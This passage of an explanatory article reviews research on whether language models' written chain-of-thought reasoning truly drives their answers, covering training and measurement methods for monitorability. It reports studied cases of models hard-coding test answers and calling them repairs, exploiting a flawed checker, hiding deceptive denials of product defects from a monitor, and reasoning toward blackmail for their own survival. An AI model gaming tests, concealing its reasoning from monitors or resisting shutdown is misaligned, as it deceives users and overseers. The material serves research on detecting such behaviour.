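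The difference matches how much the models gain from writing out their reasoning. With a chain of thought, Google's Gemma 2 9B improved from 65.4% to 89.6% on deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. So the premise looks reasonable for deduction and doubtful for anachronisms.

Researchers may be able to read an answer from the activations even if the model doesn't use it. Cox and colleagues tested whether it does by pushing the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This often flipped the final answer, and did so more often than equally large pushes in random directions. In one case, the model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A bottleneck wouldn't prevent this, because the answer would follow from the false statement.

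*MicroLens* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, using a tool that reads likely words from a model's activations. For a question whose answer was Canberra, "Canberra" already ranked first at the question mark, in layer 25 of 34, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that nine open models often settled on an answer internally at a different point in the text from where the answer appeared. In the most common mismatch, the model had already settled on an answer but kept writing out its reasoning.

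*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), which covers eleven models, finds that how much a model needs its written reasoning depends on the model and the task, and doesn't rise steadily with difficulty. A developer therefore can't assume that harder tasks make the premise true. They would have to test it for each combination of model and task, and repeat the test as models get better at reasoning without writing.

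Viteri and colleagues concede that a model could compute the answer while reading the question and then write a correct justification for it. They consider this unlikely because of the KL penalty and the length limit, but neither does much to prevent it, since a justification in normal English is close to what the original model would write and can be as short as genuine reasoning. Other models can also make use of the trained texts, which is evidence against a private code but not against a plausible justification in plain English. Their argument depends mainly on the difficulty of the task, so it is only as strong as the evidence that a particular model needs to write to solve that task.

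### Replacing the reader with a program

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had already built a different kind of bottleneck in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A language model translates the question into code with explanatory comments, and an ordinary computer program executes the code to produce the answer. The code is in Python for maths problems and, for some other tasks, in a language for logical deduction or for planning a robot's actions.

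In one of their questions, Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time to shingle a house, and Rob takes two hours. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model did not convert hours to minutes, calculated 2 × 2 + 40 as 80 + 40, and answered 120. With Lyu and colleagues' method, it wrote one line of code setting Rob's time to 2 × 60 and another setting Royce's to twice that plus 40. The Python interpreter returned the correct answer, 280.

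This method has an important advantage over Markovian training because the answer comes from a Python interpreter, which follows published rules that don't depend on the translator. In Markovian training, a language model reads the text. It may respond to features that no human would notice, and training adjusts it to suit its own writing. With code, anyone can change a number, run the program and see exactly how the answer changes. The system also reports the result the code reaches, whereas one ordinary chain of thought reached $200 and then gave the answer as 0.

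With OpenAI's Codex as the translator, the method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 63.3% to 72.3%. When Lyu and colleagues removed the interpreter and had the model predict the result of its own code, accuracy fell by 50.8 points. The interpreter was therefore doing calculations that the model couldn't reliably do. On StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the method lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 63.0%. Many of those questions are hard because they require facts that an interpreter can't supply. The model also made frequent syntax errors in the logic language.

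The guarantee covers only the code, so a reader who wants to know where the answer came from has to read the code, not just the comments. Most people will find the comments easiest to read, but the interpreter ignores them, and Lyu and colleagues' main experiments did not include any step to make them match the code. Removing the comments made little difference to accuracy on three of the four datasets tested.

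Lyu and colleagues also acknowledge that the translation stage is "still opaque". Their system determines whether an apple would sink in water by comparing two densities, 0.75 for the apple and 1 for the water. The code shows exactly how those numbers lead to "no", but not why the model generated them. In another case, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its code relied on the false statement that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. The code accurately shows how the program reached the answer, but it can't show whether the model generated that statement because it already favoured "true".

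The same thing could happen in the loan example. Suppose the translator writes a rule that refuses anyone earning less than a threshold, and sets the threshold at 60,000 for applicants in group 1 and 20,000 for everyone else. Each applicant's code contains only the threshold that applies to them, with no reference to group. Someone in group 1 who earns 40,000 could check every step of her refusal without finding a mistake, although the bank would have approved her if she had not been in group 1.

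The model has more room to add its own assumptions when the question leaves something unspecified. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar system for logic problems, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model formulates the problem correctly. A logic puzzle supplies all the premises, so anyone can compare them with the code and spot one that the model has added or changed. A loan application doesn't specify what income is high enough, so the model has to choose a threshold, and the interpreter will apply whatever number it receives.

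## Forcing reliance through the training update or the reward

Deleting the question lowers accuracy on some tasks, and it has to be done every time the model is used. A less strict approach leaves the question visible in normal use but trains the model so that it tends to answer from its written reasoning.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reliably create this tendency, because it rewards correct answers however the model reaches them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that such a reward doesn't guarantee that the answer relies on the stated reasoning, or that the stated reasoning is enough to predict the answer. Developers can try to encourage both properties by changing how training updates the model after scoring its answers, or by changing the score.

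### Four ways to change the update

Jia and colleagues generate and score the model's attempts as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and change only how they then update the model. Their methods therefore don't need a second model to judge the text.

Two of the methods act on attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens in a transformer. When the model computes token i, it gives each earlier token j a score z_ij, and a higher score lets more information from j reach i. The model can bypass its stated reasoning most directly through attention from answer tokens to prompt tokens.

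The *update mask* cuts these links while the program computes the update:

z_ij ← −∞ for every answer token i and prompt token j

An attention score of minus infinity gives a link between tokens zero weight. The model generated its answer with access to the prompt, but the update makes that answer more likely when the answer tokens can't attend to the prompt. Training therefore strengthens the connection between the reasoning text and the answer. As with Wang and colleagues' mask, information about the prompt can still reach the answer through activations at the reasoning tokens.

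The *gradient mask* leaves the links in place but stops the update from reinforcing them. A training program decides how to adjust a model by computing gradients, which measure how much a small change in each number would alter the result. The operator sg, for "stop gradient", keeps a number's value but makes the program treat it as a constant:

z'_ij = sg(G_ij z_ij) + (1 − G_ij) z_ij

G_ij is 1 for links from the answer to the prompt and 0 for all other links. The model can keep using any direct route it already has.

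*CoT Gradient* selects tokens instead of links. A transformer layer applies the same weights W to every token, and an ordinary update combines what it learns from all of them. CoT Gradient learns only from the tokens in the chain of thought:

Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

X contains the numbers that enter the layer, Y the numbers that leave it, and b a fixed offset. The mask m is 1 for tokens in the chain of thought and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The layer's output is the same as before, but training adjusts W based only on its effect on the reasoning tokens, not on its effect on the prompt or answer tokens. Training can therefore improve the answer by changing how the model processes its reasoning.

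The last method, *FACT* (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training), interferes with the prompt:

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

L is the training loss, a number that goes up as the model does worse. The gradient ∇L measures how changes to the model's internal representation of the prompt would affect that loss. The program shifts every number in the representation by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss most, then computes the training update using the altered representation. A model that depends on exact details of the prompt will do badly, which should push it to use the information in its written reasoning.

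### Hinted arithmetic

In the first experiment, Jia and colleagues trained the small model Gemma 3 1B on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt included the line "A Stanford professor guessed" followed by a number, which was correct 75% of the time. A model that always copied the professor would score 75% without doing any arithmetic. Accuracy levelled off near that figure with ordinary training and most of the new methods.

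Under ordinary training, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, but its text rarely mentioned them. With all four methods, the model mentioned the hints much more often. CoT Gradient also led to clearly more correct answers when the hint was wrong, so it reduced the model's use of the hint as well as making that use visible.

However, a text counts as mentioning the hint if the hinted number appears anywhere in it. If the professor guessed 48 and the model writes "so the result is 48", the text counts as mentioning the hint, even though a reader would think the model had calculated the number.

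To check whether the mentions mattered, Jia and colleagues changed the hinted number in either the prompt or the stated reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. They flipped the number's sign, doubled it, or replaced it with a random value. With ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With the two masks and CoT Gradient, changing the reasoning had at least roughly as much effect as changing the prompt, while the results for FACT were less consistent. This is good evidence that the methods increased reliance on the reasoning, but not that the reasoning states where the number came from.

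### Hard-coded answers in code repair

In the second experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B and 12B to repair faulty programs. The prompt showed some of the tests, and the reward depended on passing them. A model could fix the program, or it could cheat by writing a lookup table that returned the expected result for each visible test. The table would earn the full reward but fail on any other input.

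With every method, the 4B model soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but its success on hidden tests levelled off at around 32% and it used lookup tables as a shortcut more often.

The training methods did differ in how often the shortcut appeared in the text. After ordinary training, the model used lookup tables frequently but almost never showed them in its reasoning. The gradient mask failed in the same way. With the update mask, FACT and CoT Gradient, the model showed the tables much more often, most consistently with CoT Gradient. The pattern was the same in the 12B model.

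Jia and colleagues don't explain why the gradient mask worked for arithmetic but not here. One possible reason is that the answer tokens still receive information from the prompt, and training can change how later layers process it.

A solution counted as openly using a lookup table if the reasoning section also contained the table's code. In one example from Jia and colleagues, the prompt included an explicit instruction not to hard-code the tests. After ordinary training, the model wrote only about missing edge cases, then gave a lookup table as its answer. The models trained with the three more successful methods wrote the table in their reasoning, but introduced it as "a corrected version" of the program.

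This is a real improvement for a programmer checking the reasoning, who can see the table. But the surrounding text still describes a cheat as a repair and omits that the model chose it to pass the visible tests. Jia and colleagues got similar results when they had a language model judge the texts. That judge also counted building a lookup table as revealing the strategy, so its results don't establish that the models explained what they were doing.

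### Wrong hints that the model had not trained on

The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to a new kind of influence. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 17,000 maths problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 other problems. They compared only ordinary training and CoT Gradient. The two masks needed too much compute at this scale because the compute they require grows with the square of the text's length.

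CoT Gradient didn't reduce accuracy on problems without hints, and the model trained with it followed wrong hints about as often as the ordinarily trained model did. Ordinary training made the model less likely over time to mention a hint it had followed, both explicitly and implicitly. With CoT Gradient, explicit mentions stayed stable and implicit ones levelled off at around 90%.

This is the most persuasive of the three results, because the training data contained no hints for the model to learn to mention. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a response that follows a wrong hint ends with the hinted number, so the text before it will probably contain that number anyway. Explicit mentions of the hint are better evidence of honesty, and CoT Gradient kept them from declining but didn't raise them to the same level.

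In all three experiments, the shortcut supplied the content of the answer. The hinted number was the answer, and the lookup table was the program. If an answer has to come from the stated reasoning, its content has to appear there, so increasing reliance tends to expose this kind of shortcut. But in the loan model, the applicant's group determines the decision without being part of it. Success with hints and lookup tables therefore doesn't show that these methods would make a model reveal in its reasoning that it used the applicant's group.

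Jia and colleagues also knew which shortcuts to look for. They list larger models, longer tasks and subtler shortcuts among the cases they have not yet tested.

Wang and colleagues train the model on altered examples to strengthen its reliance on the stated reasoning before they apply their mask. In some examples, the question stays the same but the reasoning supports a different answer, and the model learns to give that answer. In others, the reasoning stays the same but the question contains a misleading cue or is missing, and the model learns to keep the answer that the reasoning supports. Together, this training and the mask improved overall faithfulness scores by an average of 37% over the strongest competing methods, across three models and four sets of questions.

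Those scores measure whether the answer follows the text. On the altered examples, training updates the model only on its answers, not on the text before them. The model therefore learns to ignore a misleading cue when it is given sound reasoning, but it doesn't learn what to write when it has to produce the reasoning itself. If the cue leads it to write a biased argument, the training has taught it to follow that argument.

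### Rewarding text that predicts the output

A developer can target the text more directly by changing the reward. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards texts that help a second model predict how the model that wrote them would respond to altered questions. This reward is close to the standard of counterfactual simulatability, but it requires an extra model during training.

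In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) proposed a reward that uses only the model being trained, and added it to rewards for completing tasks. In a later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), they based a separate training stage on it, with no reward for correct answers and no feedback from a monitor.

The reward estimates the mutual information between text and output for a given prompt. The model writes n responses to the same prompt x, each with a text z_i and an output o_i. The reward for response i is

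r_i = (1 / |o_i|) · [ln π(o_i | x, z_i) − ln((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

Here π(o_i | x, z_i) is the probability of the output o_i after its own text z_i. The second term uses the same output's probability averaged over the n texts. Dividing by |o_i|, the output's length in tokens, keeps the model from getting a higher reward just by writing longer outputs.

Suppose there are two texts, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own text and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is ln(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. If the two texts are identical, the output is equally likely after both, and the reward is ln 1 = 0. With two texts, the reward can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, which it reaches only when the output has zero probability after the other text.

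The completeness condition concerns how much the prompt adds to the text, whereas this reward measures how much the text adds to the prompt.

In the earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on maths problems with a checker that wrongly accepted any negative number. When the reward depended only on the checker, the model learned to write genuine-looking working, including correct steps, and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. Nobody had penalised the text for mentioning the flaw. The mutual-information reward targets this kind of failure, because an answer that has little connection with the working before it earns little reward. When Anwar and colleagues added that reward, the model never exploited the flaw, even though they were also rewarding it for looking innocent to a monitor.

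But the words don't have to be true to earn the reward. Suppose the loan model responds several times to one application and refuses half the time. Every refusal follows "income too low" and every approval follows "income sufficient". If each decision is one token long, each response earns ln 2. Each would earn the same if the refusals followed "the applicant is in group 1" instead. The reward compares only texts about the same application, so it doesn't measure whether the model refuses people in group 1 more often than others. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information can also come from an explanation made up after a decision, or from a copy of the output in the text.

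They tested whether a model would exploit this by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on difficult science questions. Under a standard prompt, 3.8% of its texts contained at least two copies of the answer. The share rose to 55.1% when the prompt said that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. It was 26.0% when the prompt described the reward in detail and explained how to exploit it. A judge model found open attempts to exploit the reward in about 1% of responses under either prompt.

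Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward. Copying the answer brings limited gains because the reward compares texts for the same question, and if they all repeat the same answer, none makes it more likely than the others do. Under the prompt that produced the most copying, the estimated mutual information rose only from 0.051 to 0.064. Still, one sentence about the evaluator changed what most of the texts looked like. And if a model repeats its answer without explaining why, a judge that looks for stated intentions won't count it as gaming.

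### Limiting what a text can lead to

A model could also earn more reward by attaching new outputs to old words, which might turn its text into a private code. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the outputs that follow a given text may change during training. They measure the change with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ_o π(o | x, z)² / π_ref(o | x, z) − 1

The sum runs over all possible outputs, and π_ref is the model before this stage of training. Suppose that, after a certain text, that model writes correct code 80% of the time and cheats 20% of the time. The divergence is 0.06 if training changes these figures to 70% and 30%, and 0.56 if it changes them to 50% and 50%. The main code experiment set a limit of 0.4 on the average divergence, and the training program increased the penalty whenever the model went over it.

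The limit lets the model write different texts. The training program uses the reward to adjust only how the model writes its text, and the limit to adjust only how it produces its output. It also gives the same reward to the most informative quarter of texts in each group, so that training focuses on improving the others.

All this discourages changes in what the model's words lead to, but it takes the starting model's use of words as the standard. If "income too low" already led to refusals before training, the limit does not discourage the model from writing those words about applicants in group 1.

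### Revelation and replacement

A cheating model can make its text more informative in two ways. In *revelation*, it keeps cheating but its text now shows the cheat. In *replacement*, it writes ordinary reasoning about the problem, followed by a program that really solves it. The reward does not inherently favor either, so the outcome depends on what the starting model can already do and what behavior training can easily produce.

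Anwar and colleagues tested the method on a version of Qwen2.5 7B that earlier training had deliberately degraded. The model usually wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and it concealed this in its text. They then measured how often the model cheated and how often a monitor that read only the text could detect it. The table gives percentages on 192 new programming problems, averaged over five training runs with the limit and three without it.

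| Model | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheats detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| After training, with limit | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| After training, without limit | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |

Without the limit, cheating fell the most and the monitor caught more of the remaining cheating, but about 69% of the programs failed even the visible tests. The monitor also raised false alarms on a fifth of the programs that didn't cheat. The limit therefore did a lot to keep the model useful.

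Anwar and colleagues then had the starting model and the model they had trained with the limit write code from each other's texts. The starting model's texts led to correct code 12.0% of the time when the starting model used them and 10.8% when the trained model did. The trained model's texts led to correct code 47.6% of the time when the starting model used them and 48.2% when the trained model did. Training had therefore changed which texts the model wrote, but had hardly changed what it did with a given text.

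This is strong evidence for replacement. The result is good for anyone who wants working programs, and it confirms that the text influences the code. It is much weaker evidence about honesty, because a model that has stopped cheating on a problem has no cheating to disclose on that problem.

The evidence that the model revealed more of its cheating is that the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats, up from 1.4%. Undetected cheats fell from 85% of all programs to 17%, mainly because the model cheated less. The remaining cheats may come from different problems, or be of a kind that is easier to spot, so the higher detection rate doesn't prove that the model became more open about the cheats it used to hide.

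Results from a second degraded model are better evidence. The model, based on GPT-OSS-120B, played a customer-service agent that denied known product defects while making its plan hard to see in its text. After training, it denied the defect in 24.5% of the cases that had one, down from 55.6%, although the figure varied widely between runs. The monitor detected 39.5% of the denials before training and 93.1% after. When Anwar and colleagues counted only scenarios in which the model lied at least once both before and after training, detection still rose from 38.6% to 92.6%, so a change in which scenarios produced lies can't explain the improvement.

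The monitor in this experiment was instructed to report deception only if the text showed both that the model knew about the defect and that it planned to deny it. The trained model's text therefore showed that the model's lies were deliberate, even if it didn't explain why the model told them.

### Results on ordinary models

Restoring openness that earlier training removed may be easier than creating it in a model that never had it. The degraded models came from ordinary ones that could already write more informative texts. Anwar and colleagues say it is not yet established whether the gains extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

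They also tested models that nobody had deliberately degraded. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on three sets of harmful requests, then had monitors read part of its text and predict whether the response would be safe. They scored the predictions so that safe and unsafe responses counted equally and guessing would get 50%. One monitor improved from 63.8% to 74.6% on a set called HarmBench, and from 64.5% to 69.8% on SORRY-Bench. A second monitor also improved on all three sets. These gains are in monitorability, not in the honesty of the model's reasoning.

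The gains in reliance were smaller. On 198 science questions, Anwar and colleagues looked for stretches of reasoning that measurably changed the probability of GPT-OSS-120B's final answer. Before training, 41.9% of its reasoning texts contained at least one, compared with 43.4% or 45.5% afterwards, depending on the limit. The margins of error overlapped heavily. With the looser limit, the average text also grew from 71 sentences to 115, so it had more chances to contain such a stretch.

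They also trained the smaller GPT-OSS-20B and tested it on 100 ethical judgements, using a prompt that favoured answer B. The share of texts with a stretch of reasoning that affected the answer rose from 24% to 32%, while the model chose B about as often as before, 30% of the time against 29%. The experiment measured whether the reasoning affected the answer, but not whether the text acknowledged the prompt's bias towards B.

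## Measuring how far the answer depends on the text

Researchers can test whether an answer relies on the chain of thought by shortening or editing the text, hiding it from the answer tokens, or replacing the activations it produces. These tests can give very different results for the same model, and each can mislead in its own way.

### Cutting the text short or inserting an error

Most tests of reliance follow two that Lanham and colleagues ran in 2023 on a model with 175 billion parameters. In the first, they cut off the chain of thought after each sentence, asked for an answer, and recorded how often it matched the answer the model gave after the full chain of thought. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

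These changes didn't always improve the answers. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil service exam, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet AQuA was the only task where the model relied more on its reasoning. A gain in accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for testing that reliance directly.

If the model gives the same answer after its reasoning is cut short, it may still have used the missing sentences the first time. The question is still in its input, so it may now work out the rest without writing it down. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because reasoning that stops halfway is unusual input and can itself cause errors.

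In the second test, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and had the model continue from there. One question said that 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a TV, and that 24% of those owners have at least four TVs. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model used the wrong figure, even though the question still gave the correct one, and calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. The options didn't include 6%, so it chose 4.67%.

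A model that notices an inserted mistake may correct it and return to its original answer. The test then gives it the same score as a model that never used the text, even though it had to read the mistake to correct it.

Models may also disregard a sentence that they would not have written themselves. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took chains of thought in which a model decides to blackmail someone and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains of thought had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. When the researchers instead had the model generate possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning, the effect was much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped entirely. Artificial edits can therefore make the reasoning look less influential than it is.

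### Deleting one step

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 leading models. They gave each model the question and the remaining sentences, then checked whether its answer changed. On 486 medical questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 changed its answer after only 1.7% of deletions. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like this "decorative".

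Their own example shows why the figure is hard to interpret. A model lists a patient's recent heart procedure, mottled skin, kidney injury and raised count of one type of white blood cell. It then writes that the most likely diagnosis is cholesterol embolization syndrome and answers B. If someone deletes the line about the blood cells, the model can still copy the diagnosis from the remaining text. The other findings still support it, and the question still contains the blood count. The deleted line may have been important when the model wrote the diagnosis, but this test can't detect that.

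A model can also depend heavily on its written reasoning without depending on any one sentence. On GSM8K maths problems, Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese open model, got 2% right when it had to answer immediately and 96% when it could reason first. Yet deleting a sentence from its reasoning changed its answer only 1.4% of the time.

Basu and Chakraborty consider the objection that models may have redundant reasoning. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, each sufficient alone, deleting one step can change the answer at most 1/k of the time. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified film reviews as positive or negative, 0.1% of deletions changed its answer. They infer that the model would need at least 1,000 independent routes, which they consider absurd, so they reject redundancy as an explanation.

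But their formula sets a maximum of 1,000 routes, not a minimum. Two routes are enough to produce a score of zero, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact.

High scores on this test also need checking, because they can come from errors in how answers are extracted. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer after 88.3% of deletions on the film reviews, which Basu and Chakraborty take as evidence of genuine reasoning. But when they gave it the review and one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Random guesses between "positive" and "negative" would match about half the time, so many of its replies were probably missing or unreadable, and the test may have counted them as changed answers. In Claude's results on sorting news articles by topic, the extraction program was picking up category names mentioned in passing. Correcting it lowered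 Claude's score from 73% to 3.5%.

If the model continues writing after a sentence is deleted, it may also restate the missing idea. Macar and colleagues therefore removed a sentence, had the model continue, and intervened again whenever the same idea came back. In the blackmail scenario, statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four interventions, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Statements that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and affected the decision more. Before the researchers controlled for ideas coming back, all types of sentence had seemed about equally important.

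### Steps that matter and steps that look important

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps without altering any of them. They had a model complete its response 50 times from the point just before a step and 50 times from the point just after it. A step's importance is the change in how often these completions reach the original answer:

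A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the question and the text so far, and a is the next step. V is the probability of reaching the original answer from s, and Q is that probability once the model has also written step a.

In one geometry problem, the model produced two steps that look like routine self-checking. The first, about a possible mistake in the problem setup, had no effect. The second, about whether point A was in the wrong place, uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

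Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it produces a lasting change of more than 10 percentage points. With thinking mode off, only 1.8% of the small model Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential. They then asked other language models to identify these steps from the text. The best model did better than chance, but its score was about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

Training the judges for this task helped mainly when the original answer was wrong. Among the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained judges rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in responses with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in responses with correct ones. Readers therefore get little help from the text in finding which step led to a correct answer. Consequential steps may be easier to identify in responses with wrong answers because they are often the last line, where the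 model states an answer it hasn't supported.

This measure scores a step by how far it changes the expected outcome, so it can miss steps that the model uses. Suppose a model evaluates a long logical expression and always gets the intermediate results right. Its success is nearly certain before it writes any given step, so that step scores close to zero, even though a different intermediate result could still have changed the answer.

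The same problem affects one of Du and colleagues' broader conclusions. When Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode was turned on, the share of responses likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that thinking works mainly by ensuring that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But each of the 50 completions includes the rest of the reasoning, so a model whose answer depends on every line would produce the same result if it reliably got every line right.

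### Hiding the text and measuring gradients

Jia and colleagues measured reliance by calculating the answer's probabilities twice, once normally and once with a mask that stops the answer tokens from attending to the chain of thought. They compared the two sets of probabilities using the KL divergence:

KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% with the text available, and 50% each with the text masked. The score is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If masking changes nothing, the score is zero. A companion measure masks the prompt instead, and a large change suggests that the answer comes directly from the prompt.

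These scores are hard to interpret when the model is almost certain of its answer. If masking reduces that answer's probability from nearly 100% to 1%, the score is about 4.6, while a drop to 0.01% gives a score of about 9.2. The second score is twice as high, even though the model would almost never give that answer in either case. Jia and colleagues found that their companion measure became unstable in this way on a model trained for code repair.

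They also compared the gradients at different tokens, to see how sensitive the answer is to each. The text's share of the total is

Grad-Nec = Σ_{t in C} g_t / Σ_t g_t

where g_t is the size of the gradient at token t. If the gradients add up to 2 for the prompt, 6 for the text and 2 for the answer, the text's share is 60%. This avoids deleting anything, but it concerns only very small changes, and replacing a whole sentence may have a different effect. A longer text can also collect a larger share just because it has more tokens.

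To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on difficult science questions with added hints, using only cases where the hint changed the answer. Other language models judged that the text acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3 and 54.3% for DeepSeek, so the researchers expected Qwen3 to score higher on reliance. It did on the gradient measure, but hiding the text changed Qwen3's answers less than DeepSeek's, so the masking measure ranked the two models in the wrong order.

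One possible reason is that the hint stays visible when the mask hides the text. A model can openly say that it is following the hint, then give the same answer without the text. Qwen3's small change might then accurately measure its low reliance on the text, even though the model was more open about its reasons. But this would not explain why the gradient measure gave the opposite ranking.

Jia and colleagues prefer the gradient measures, partly because of this comparison. The comparison is weak evidence, because even a meaningless measure has a 50% chance of ordering two models correctly. The differences were statistically significant, but that shows only that the models differ on each measure, not that any measure tracks honesty.

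### Editing words and patching activations

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the Colosseum prompt but replace the activation at one layer and position with the corresponding activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts, and if the output stays the same, the information was somewhere else.

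Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared patching with text editing on the same problems in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* Their prompts list facts about made-up names, in the form "The r of X is Y". The model starts from one name, follows two to six facts from name to name, and writes down each name it reaches. For every step, the researchers chose a replacement name and included in the prompt the facts needed to continue from it, so they could predict the exact answer the model should give if it used the changed step.

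Editing the text meant replacing the name in a step, cutting off everything after it, and having the model continue. Patching the model meant leaving the words unchanged and replacing the activations at that name with activations from a run in which the model had written the other name. For Qwen3-4B, editing led to the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases and patching in 76.9%. Patching random positions did so in only 11.3%, so most of the stated steps affected the answer through their content.

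The gap between text editing and patching was 20.2 percentage points on two-step problems and 6.6 on six-step problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates reliance, especially on easy problems, and that researchers should treat its scores as upper limits.

However, patching may understate reliance. An edited word affects all later computation, while a patch at layer 8 leaves the original word in the layers below, where it can still affect later tokens. The researchers estimated the most that patching could achieve by patching the underlying fact in the prompt and having the model write its whole chain of thought again. This produced the predicted answer 83% of the time, still less often than text editing did, so at least some of the gap may come from the limits of patching.

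The gap may also be larger on short problems simply because more of the edits there replaced the answer itself, which the model then only had to copy. Patching worked 75% to 79% of the time at every length, so the gap narrowed on longer problems because editing worked less often. The researchers changed every step, including the last one, which already names the answer. That step accounted for half of the edits on two-step problems but only one in six on six-step problems.

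Patching can also miss an influence spread across many positions. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) traced how a suggestion in the prompt affected two models. Patching both the question and certain filler words in the response recovered only 16.2% of the effect in one model and 19.3% in the other. So if patching a few chosen positions has little effect, that is weak evidence that the model ignored something.

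### Does reliance rise with difficulty?

Using patching, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that Qwen3-4B's reliance on its stated reasoning changed little as problems got longer. For the weaker Qwen3-1.7B, reliance fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones. By contrast, Jia and Mu (2026) report in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that reliance rises as tasks get harder for a model.

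The researchers took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, removed everything after that step and had the model continue. They counted the model as following the altered step if its final answer was wrong. The table gives the percentage of problems where this happened, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (exam questions) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) |
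|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

The columns aren't fully comparable, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in the GSM8K problems but made verbal changes in the others. Their best evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where the format and types of change were the same throughout. Gemma followed the altered step in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. The BIG-Bench Hard figures are probably too high, partly because the scoring program misread some correct answers. When people checked a random sample, the rate for Gemma was 24% instead of 44%, still above the 15% for MMLU.

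DeepSeek's model doesn't fit the pattern well. It had learned from a model trained to reason through reinforcement learning, and it seems to have corrected more of the altered steps, so its low scores may come from checking the text rather than ignoring it.

The two studies also define difficulty differently. Jia and Mu measure it by how often the model gets a task right. On an easy task, the model can often find the answer without its text, so it can recover from a bad step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane make problems harder by adding steps. This lengthens the work but doesn't remove another way to reach the answer, because the names in their problems are invented and the model can't recall the answer even to a short problem.

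They also count success differently. Jia and Mu count any wrong answer, while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count only the predicted one. A weak model that answers wrongly after a change, but without following the change, can therefore score high on the first test and low on the second. This would help explain why Llama, which was less accurate than Gemma, seemed to rely more on its text, while Qwen3-1.7B seemed to rely less on its text for long problems. Such errors can't explain all of Jia and Mu's results, though, because the continuations with wrong answers also reused more of the inserted wording.

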